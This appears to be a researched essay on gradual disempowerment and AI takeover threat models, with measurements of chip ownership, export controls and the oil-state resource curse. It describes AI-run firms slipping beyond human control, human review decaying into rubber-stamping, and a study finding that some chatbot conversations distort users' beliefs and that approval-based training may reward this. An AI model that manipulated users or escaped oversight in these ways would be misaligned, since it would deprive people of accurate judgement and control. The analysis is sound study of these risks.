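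In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about companies that automate their management. Software for managers becomes so good that managers let it run their staff, and firms that refuse it fall behind. Automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other, too fast for regulators to follow. Consumers get cheap goods, so nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people realise that the firms are not working for human survival, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen.

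Critch then retells the story, once with engineers automated before managers and once with banks that automate themselves to keep up. Each version ends the same way because competition drives it, no matter who takes each step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than holding back one member, so Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as aligning individual AI systems.

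The ending is the weakest part of the story. An automated firm might compete just as well if its AI stayed loyal to its shareholders, and a loyal AI would have reason to protect the oxygen they need. Critch assumes instead that the firms' real objectives come from training and that nobody fully understands them. With loyal AI, the danger would be limited to damage that all the firms cause together and none can stop alone. Governments have sometimes managed to regulate that kind of damage, as with pollution.

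*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) places such scenarios in a wider framework that distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing the world's resources. An accumulative one begins with smaller disruptions that wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The paper's example is set in 2040, after years of disinformation, surveillance and mass unemployment. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a response. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

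Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is also cumulative, but it does not require a collapse. The economy could grow and public services could improve while people lose control of both. This difference matters for the concentration of power because a general collapse might destroy powerful organisations too.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weaker evidence that recovery is impossible. She concludes that decisive and accumulative risks need different safeguards. Decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. Accumulative risks would require regulators in many sectors to share data and watch for combined effects, as financial regulators do.

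### Control that survives only in form

Suppose the law requires an official to approve every decision that an AI system makes about welfare benefits. If the office handles 1,000 decisions a day and spends ten minutes on each, it needs about 21 officials working eight hours. If the load then grows to 100,000 decisions a day, the same staff have six seconds for each one. They still approve every decision, but they no longer have time to read the files.

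The office has other options. Suppose 1% of the AI's decisions are wrong and a ten-minute review catches nine out of ten errors.

| Arrangement | Decisions a day | Reviewers | Wrong decisions | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes for every decision | 1,000 | 21 | 10 | 9 |
| Ten minutes for every decision | 100,000 | 2,083 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Six seconds for every decision | 100,000 | 21 | 1,000 | Few |
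| Ten minutes for a random 1% | 100,000 | 21 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Ten minutes for the 1% the AI finds most doubtful | 100,000 | 21 | 1,000 | Depends on the AI |

The random sample catches only nine of 1,000 errors, so it does little for the people whose claims the AI decides wrongly. But the office can use it to estimate how often the AI is wrong, and then change the rules or suspend the system. If the AI chooses the sample, reviewers may catch more errors, but they see only the kinds that the AI can detect. People can therefore give up individual decisions and still control the system, provided that reviewers don't simply defer to the AI and the office keeps staff who can decide claims without it. Without those staff, suspending the system would stop benefit payments.

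Sienicki and Sienicki represent effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no meaningful influence. The office could fall from near 1 to near 0 on this scale without any change in its legal powers. They point out that the scale doesn't show how influence is distributed. A society in which ten people controlled everything might still score well.

### What disempowerment requires

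In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". People suffer domination if AI has illegitimate power over them. A good basketball coach's power over the players is legitimate, by contrast, because they consent to it and benefit from it. People suffer incapacitation if they can no longer build good lives. Humanity suffers disenfranchisement if it loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

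Bales also distinguishes power over others from power to do things. If one party dominates, another must be dominated. But a researcher who cures cancer gains the power to do many things, and so do the patients. More capable AI therefore doesn't necessarily make people less powerful. An argument that it does needs a further premise, such as that AI takes resources people need.

His paper covers AI systems that actively seize power, not gradual disempowerment, but the distinctions apply to both. Relative disempowerment is disenfranchisement alone, while absolute disempowerment also includes incapacitation. A comfortable population that no longer decides anything important would still have lost something, though people will disagree about how much.

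Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment by AI takeover fairly strong if AI is far more capable than people and pursues large, long-term goals without limit. But he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative. The gradual route doesn't require AI with such goals, because competition between companies and between states would drive disempowerment instead. Bales mentions that many modest AI systems could together strip people of resources, as locusts strip vegetation, but he doesn't model this. Proponents of the gradual theory therefore still have to show that competition is strong enough to cause radical disempowerment.

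### Objections and replies

Owners and voters would keep their legal rights but might be unable to use them effectively. Shareholders could still dismiss a board, and a parliament could still ban an AI system. But Christiano suggests that investors might own ever more valuable companies while their advisers manipulated them into believing that they were having an effect on the world. Military leaders might give orders that nobody carried out. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which elected representatives ratify whatever algorithms recommend. These are scenarios, not evidence, but they show why a board's right to switch off its AI would be of little use without reliable information about what the AI is doing and some other way to run the company.

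A more optimistic objection is that well-aligned AI would warn its users. Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano, expected one of two extremes. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to align other systems and undo most of the damage, unless they had already lost the power to do so, in which case they would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

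Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning individual systems isn't enough. An AI could truthfully tell a manager that everyone will be worse off if all firms automate, and that this firm will go bankrupt if it alone refuses. The warning alone would change nothing, but the same AI might help the firms negotiate an agreement and check that everyone kept it. The strength of the objection depends on whether AI improves cooperation as quickly as it intensifies competition, which nobody knows yet.

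People might also notice what was happening and resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for modelling only feedback that makes matters worse. The Luddites, English textile workers, revolted against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers later broke threshing machines. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI differently, which makes uniform worldwide disempowerment less likely.

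Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Christiano expected some states to slow down but then fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. The theory is therefore compatible with strikes and setbacks, as long as automation eventually resumes. But resistance weakens the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent, because one country that resisted successfully could serve as an example to others.

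The most fundamental objection to the theory is that people could keep their influence even if their labour were needed less. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. A defender of the theory can reply that pensioners live in states that still need most other citizens, so their position doesn't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that decision-makers who keep people involved will lose out to those who don't. This is plausible for firms, which regularly go bankrupt, but less so for states, which can be inefficient and still survive for a long time. An inefficient democracy might last for generations unless its rivals could threaten it militarily. Gradual disempowerment is therefore more likely if there is also a race between blocs.

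### Follow-up research

The largest empirical study connected with the theory, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns individuals. The researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Merely losing a skill didn't count, so someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars is no less empowered by their definition.

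Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, and it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and health. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted sending them and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is uncertain, since the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers who train models on user approval may therefore reward them for failing to warn people, which weakens the hope that aligned AI would do so.

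The study mostly measures the potential for harm in single conversations, so it can't show that any institution has escaped human control. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two are connected because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, important work will stop reflecting human values before AI works independently.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how such reliance might grow. In each round, a person follows an AI adviser with probability ε and otherwise does what he or she would have done anyway. The next state of the world therefore follows

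(1 − ε) × the person's own course + ε × the advised course

An adviser with an ε of 0.1 determines one in ten of a person's actions, and one with an ε of 0.6 determines six in ten. In this model, ε rises when the person uses the advice and falls when they don't, whereas most simple models would hold it constant. An adviser can therefore give up influence now to gain more later. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, such as a driver who is told to turn, infers that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. This is a large omission because forming their own plans is how people keep control while taking advice.

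*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of the theory as a flowchart that leads from capable AI to displaced workers to people who can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection has to come after AI is deployed, through how society integrates it and meets people's needs. None of this work yet tests the central claim that institutions stop serving people they no longer need.

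### Proposals to measure and protect human influence

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They would start by measuring disempowerment. Economists could record AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and count the major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Researchers could track how much popular culture people still create. The complexity of new laws could roughly indicate whether citizens can understand them. A high AI share wouldn't prove a loss of control, as the example of the benefits office shows, so it would also help to record how often people overrule AI systems and whether they could manage without them.

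Governments could also limit AI directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue progressively. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mainly as stopgaps. The incentive to evade a rule grows with the value of the AI it forbids, and a country that imposed limits alone might lose influence to countries that didn't.

They therefore also want to strengthen people's ability to steer society, for example through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. Giving people more direct votes might not be enough, since a state that follows public opinion closely is more vulnerable to anyone who can manipulate that opinion. For the long run, they call for research on how to align whole systems of people,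 institutions and machines, though they admit it isn't yet clear what success would look like.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and argues that governments must pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But the tax would itself give governments an income that doesn't depend on people's work, which could weaken that incentive. Paying the revenue directly to citizens, under a law that later governments would find hard to repeal, would reduce this danger.

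## Measurements of who owns chips, models and revenue

A tax on the use of AI would be fairly easy to collect if a handful of companies owned the chips and models that everyone relies on. The number of companies varies along the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the chips in data centres, where developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models. Other companies build applications on those models.

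Few of these companies publish the necessary numbers. Most of the available figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that pieces them together from financial reports, analysts' estimates, customs records and satellite images. Other sources often repeat its estimates, so two that agree may not be independent.

### The concentration index

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with n equal firms scores 10,000/n. US authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so a market with five equal firms (2,000) is highly concentrated and one with six (1,667) is not. Because squaring gives large shares more weight, a market in which one firm has a 43% share is over the threshold however small the other firms are.

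The authorities use the index mainly to judge mergers. If two firms with 10% each merge, they contribute 400 points instead of 200. The index depends on how the market is defined and on whether shares are measured in money, units or something else, which matters a great deal for AI chips.

### Nvidia and TSMC

Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026. That share contributes 83² = 6,889 points to the index. A single rival that sold all the rest would add 289 points, and hundreds of tiny rivals would add almost nothing, so the index is between 6,889 and 7,178, nearly four times the threshold.

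The 83% figure is second-hand, and Nvidia's share is smaller when measured by computing power. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and that Nvidia accounts for a little over 60% of it. Price probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values the chips Google designs at what Google pays its suppliers, but values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's share of value therefore partly reflects how much it can charge. Even a 60% share contributes 3,600 points, twice the threshold.

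Nvidia also depends on its customers. According to its disclosures, which Epoch AI uses to estimate who owns the chips, its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Customers that large can bargain with Nvidia, and Google and Amazon can also use chips they designed themselves.

Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, which adds 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. This figure is also second-hand, and it covers all advanced chips, not only those for AI. Customs data give it some support, since almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Competing chip designers therefore rely on the same island, and a war or blockade there would hit all of them at once.

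### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, measured in simple operations per second. This is the chip's rated speed, and real performance varies with the task.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns AI chips with the computing power of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. These are the approximate figures for the five largest American owners at the end of 2025:

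| Owner | H100 equivalents | Share of world total | Points on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% | 169 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% | 121 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| All five | 14.25 million | 71% | 1,229 |

If no other owner is larger than Oracle, the remaining 29% can add at most 145 points. That keeps the index below 1,400, so ownership of computing power is not highly concentrated by the American standard. But it is becoming more concentrated. The same five companies owned 63% in the first quarter of 2024.

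Stead and Hobbs write that three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of AI compute. According to Epoch AI's figures, those three own about 55%, and the share passes two-thirds only when Meta and Oracle are included. The claim probably comes from Epoch AI's finding about all five companies. The difference matters because Meta and Oracle are large enough to give customers or investors an alternative, although Meta has no cloud business.

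Epoch AI's figures for chip sales are also estimates, and most of their ranges span a factor of about two. The group is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's own chips.

### Models and applications

Market share is harder to define for frontier models, the most capable ones available. One measure is how much computing power each developer uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest goes to less visible tasks, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The leading developers' share was growing, though, because they were adding capacity faster than the world as a whole.

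OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google therefore supplies a company that competes with its own models. SpaceX's AI division owns the chips at Colossus 2, a huge data centre in Tennessee, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic among the users. A supplier that competes with its customer could favour its own models when chips are scarce, but it could then lose one of its largest customers to another cloud provider.

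Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns against looking at models alone, because several models may rely on one cloud provider or chip supplier. Customers can then have a wide choice of products and still depend on the same infrastructure.

Observers disagree about how open the model market is. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argued that the important players had hardly changed in two years, naming Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra pointed to the many laboratories whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4. Both can be right, because it is much easier to match an old model than to lead. Five leading developers of equal size would still make a highly concentrated market even if they undercut each other's prices every week, because the concentration index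 measures the number and size of firms, not how hard they compete.

The evidence on prices is mixed too. DeepSeek's cheap model and the price wars that Morozov described put pressure on AI sellers to charge less. But the AI Now Institute found that cloud companies were automatically adding AI features to office software and raising the price. A business with years of documents in that software can't easily refuse.

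User numbers are a weak measure of concentration in applications, because someone can use two chatbots without either company losing a customer. Revenue is more informative. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Revenue data are also relevant to Varoufakis's prediction that AI companies will have to make their money by steering what people buy. Google and Meta credit AI with recent growth in their advertising businesses, which fits his prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic have rapidly increased their revenue by selling AI itself, which does not fit it, but his prediction is about the long run.

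### What open-weight models can and can't spread

A developer has less control over customers who use an open-weight model, because once they have downloaded it, the developer can't raise its price, change how it behaves or take it away. Chinese developers release many of the best-known open-weight models, and Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States also release some.

Such models are a useful counterweight only if they are nearly as good as the best closed ones. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the writer Dan Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. A model that far behind may be good enough for drafting contracts or answering customers, and the option of switching to it limits what OpenAI can charge. But in an intelligence explosion, a six-month lag could be decisive.

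Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips, and serving more users takes more of them. A small firm can run an open-weight model on rented servers, but a company serving 100 million people needs a large part of a data centre, which it will probably rent from one of the companies in the table. The big cloud companies offer open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they earn money whichever the customer chooses. A cloud company may even gain by giving a model away, since cheaper models increase demand for its servers.

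Open weights therefore move power away from model developers but not from the owners of compute. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that this affects the race between countries, because America's own chips and clouds help Chinese models spread. Customers might then depend on both an American data centre and a Chinese model.

### The gap between the United States and China

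Compute is far more concentrated by country than by company. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If the two countries were firms, they would contribute 72² + 10² = 5,284 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, roughly four times the index for corporate owners.

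Epoch AI derived these shares from Taiwanese customs records. Drawing on the same research, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's chips but a much smaller share of computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

An earlier Epoch AI estimate put Chinese companies' share lower still, at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it left out smuggled chips and any computing power the companies rented abroad. Epoch AI separately estimated that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents by then, with a median of 660,000. On a world total of about 20 million, the median would raise China's share to between 8% and 9%, and the full range of estimates would put it between about 7% and 13%. Smuggling therefore adds a lot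 to China's computing power but doesn't come close to closing the gap.

Individual data centres show how large the gap can be. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated how much heat these could remove, which roughly indicates how much power the computers can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them also showed signs of activity, such as moving fans and water vapour.

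They then inferred from the company's chip sales that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each with about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, and 8,000 of an older model. They estimated the total at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. By 27 November 2026, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 had reached 1,475,000, which would lower the Chinese site's share to 5.5%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, still less than a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

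The comparison is weak evidence of the two countries' totals, because China could spread its chips over many smaller sites. But Colossus 2 alone now has more capacity than the roughly one million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. The comparison matters more for training, which is easier with many chips in one place.

China trails the United States by less in models than in chips. The United States has about seven times as much compute. If China's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the world's rate, it would take about 20 months to reach the present American level. Chinese models are only six to nine months behind. Chinese laboratories may devote more of their chips to training or use them more efficiently, and they may also learn from American models. Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, accuses the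 laboratories of extracting those models' capabilities by deception. The American lead in compute has not so far produced an equally long lead in AI, which weakens the case that a lead in compute brings a decisive strategic advantage.

### Export controls

American policy is one reason for the gap. From October 2022, companies needed a licence from the US government to ship the most advanced chips to China, and its default was to refuse. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. The Commerce Department now decides case by case, and the government negotiated a 25% share of the revenue.

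Chinese companies had also been renting the same chips in data centres outside China, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the size of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

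The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned customers, because smugglers might divert chips through these countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it aims to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. While tightening controls on chips, the rule formally removed most of a January 2025 regulation that would have controlled the export of some model weights.

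Enforcement of export controls on chips has been poor. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China.

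*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates how different policies would affect the compute installed in the United States compared with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In its transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

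| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the gap whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly, but they may also affect how quickly it grows. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner. If strict controls caused Chinese production to grow quickly, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under a transactional policy with slow growth. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies.

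Slow growth looks more likely at present. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks that share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. Huawei has also put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, according to a September report, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

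China also has some leverage. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Even a small share can be a serious bottleneck if there is no other supplier. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that a disruption to chip supplies would hurt China 2.7 times as much as the United States.

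### From market share to power

A high market share is good evidence of dependence. It shows where customers would struggle to find another supplier and where one failure would do the most damage. Marciniak argues that a company comes closest to governing people when its service is important to economic or social life, the service is hard to replace, the company's decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. Of these conditions, market share helps assess only whether the service is hard to replace, and how easily customers can switch matters as much for that.

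Nvidia's share is among the largest in the supply chain, but the American government decides which Chinese companies may buy its chips. In November 2026, Nvidia's board removed Huang and then reinstated him 11 days later, saying that it had received input from senior levels of the government. Nvidia may also influence the government. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation into one of Nvidia's customers after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials. An index of 6,889 does not measure which of them has more influence over the other.

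The figures for companies and for countries therefore support different routes to concentrated power, although they largely describe the same chips. The data centres of Google, Microsoft and Amazon are evidence for techno-feudalism if the companies can resist Washington, but they strengthen an American bloc if Washington can direct them. For now, the high concentration by country and the working export controls favour the American bloc interpretation, at least for sales to China.

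Market shares are almost useless for measuring gradual disempowerment. If 1,000 banks of equal size each let a different company's AI decide who gets a loan, people would no longer make those decisions, but the concentration index would be only 10 for both lending and lending software.

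## Historical evidence from oil states, coups and chartered companies

History can help show whether a government would keep serving people it no longer needed, which market shares can't, because some governments have lived on oil instead of taxes, and a trading company once ruled much of India.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that depends on taxes therefore builds schools, while one that relies on oil revenue needs only enough people to extract and export the oil.

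Political scientists call countries of the second kind rentier states. Many of them are poorer and worse governed than their natural resources would suggest, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect. If a few AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, the government would get no return from providing schools and hospitals for everyone else.

Drago and Laine think AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, and they still need human officials and soldiers. AI would remove both limits. Some people object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that the government would have no incentive to pay for them. This reply is convincing if the government is a dictatorship, but less so if parents can vote politicians out, so the argument also requires elections to stop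 working.

The theory suggests tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. That share was 11.5% in the average OECD country (mostly rich democracies) in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a shift towards the oil states' figures as a sign that the curse was taking hold, which they consider the default outcome. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) also explores how AI could concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, but calls this a tail risk.

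### Whether oil hinders democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) was the first careful statistical test of the political part of the resource curse to use data from around the world. Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and scored each country from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. He estimated how oil exports affected the score five years later, controlling for income, religion, OECD membership, the country's earlier score and worldwide trends.

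Oil lowered the score, but the income it brought raised it. Ross's main estimates amount to

change in score = −0.0346 × oil exports as a percentage of output + 0.922 × ln(new income / old income)

If a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,720 finds a field producing $10 billion of oil a year, its output grows from $34.4 billion to $44.4 billion, and oil exports make up 22.5% of the new total. The oil lowers its score by 0.78 points and the extra income raises it by 0.24, a net loss of 0.54. With a starting income of $8,000, the same field would lower the score by only 0.16 points. A country as dependent on oil as Angola or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points from the oil itself.

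Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and the income mostly goes to them rather than to the state.

This design relies heavily on comparisons between countries, which is a weakness because Saudi Arabia, for example, differs from Denmark in much more than oil. Ross found that the effect of oil shrank by about 60% once he allowed for anything else peculiar to the Arabian Peninsula. A stricter method, country fixed effects, compares each country only with its own past. Ross reports in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect with this method.

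Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, focused on that stricter comparison, extended the data back as far as 1800, and found no evidence of a resource curse. They also followed 53 resource-dependent countries over time and concluded that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed about the period before the 1970s, but they found a strong effect after about 1980, even with country fixed effects. Most of the world became more democratic in those years, so the 53 countries should be compared with countries that had less oil. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

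Until the late 1960s, seven Western oil companies took most of the income from oil outside the West. Oil seemed to protect dictators only after governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, this was because the state then received the money. AI revenue now goes to private companies, as oil revenue once did, so the intelligence curse would occur only if governments taxed or took over much of that revenue. If they can't, the owners keep it, and the problem is closer to techno-feudalism.

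Researchers still disagree about whether oil hindered democracy after 1980. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers and Indonesia became democratic, and oil may have helped some new democracies survive. There is reasonable evidence that oil money can help an existing autocracy last, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

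### What Norway and Oman show

Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, more than $300,000 per citizen, and the country is among the richest and most democratic in the world. They attribute this to Norway having been a stable democracy from 1905, with honest officials and a critical press, long before it found oil. They cite research by Masi and Ricciuti showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not.

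This is encouraging for the United States and Europe, where many of the leading AI companies are. Most of the oil research is about why autocracies stay autocratic, not whether established democracies collapse. But Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and its government still needs teachers, soldiers and tax collectors, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that could do without its people.

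Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently autocrats can spend similar resource incomes. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of the two by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the wealth. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt provide public services to keep the peace.

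People can retain some influence over a ruler who doesn't need their work if they can still frighten him. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last once AI could detect nearly every plot and autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. The oil states support one claim in the theory of gradual disempowerment, that a government's dependence on its people can affect how it treats them. They provide no evidence of what happens when a government doesn't need people for its police and army either, because no oil state has been in that position.

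### Whether mass armies widened the vote

Kulveit and colleagues also link political rights to the state's need for willing soldiers. Drago and Laine take an early example from *Anarchy as Architect*, by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had the best weapons, which concentrated power. When plentiful iron made it possible to arm large numbers of infantry, power spread and economic inequality fell.

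The evidence on voting is mixed. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle" before most men gained the vote in 1909. In 1918, after four years of war, Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

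But Prussia had universal military service from 1814 and kept a voting system weighted towards the rich until 1918. Russia made men of every class liable to conscription in 1874, more than 30 years before it had an elected national parliament. Britain widened the vote in 1867 and 1884 without conscription. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893, whereas Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, despite their country's large citizen army. Major wars also brought strikes, revolutions and a shortage of workers, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of military service.

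Mass armies therefore gave some people a strong argument for the vote, but they were neither necessary nor sufficient for winning it. Political rights can also outlast the need that helped to create them. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone as a result. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though, because both governments still relied on volunteers to fight and on everyone else to work and pay taxes.

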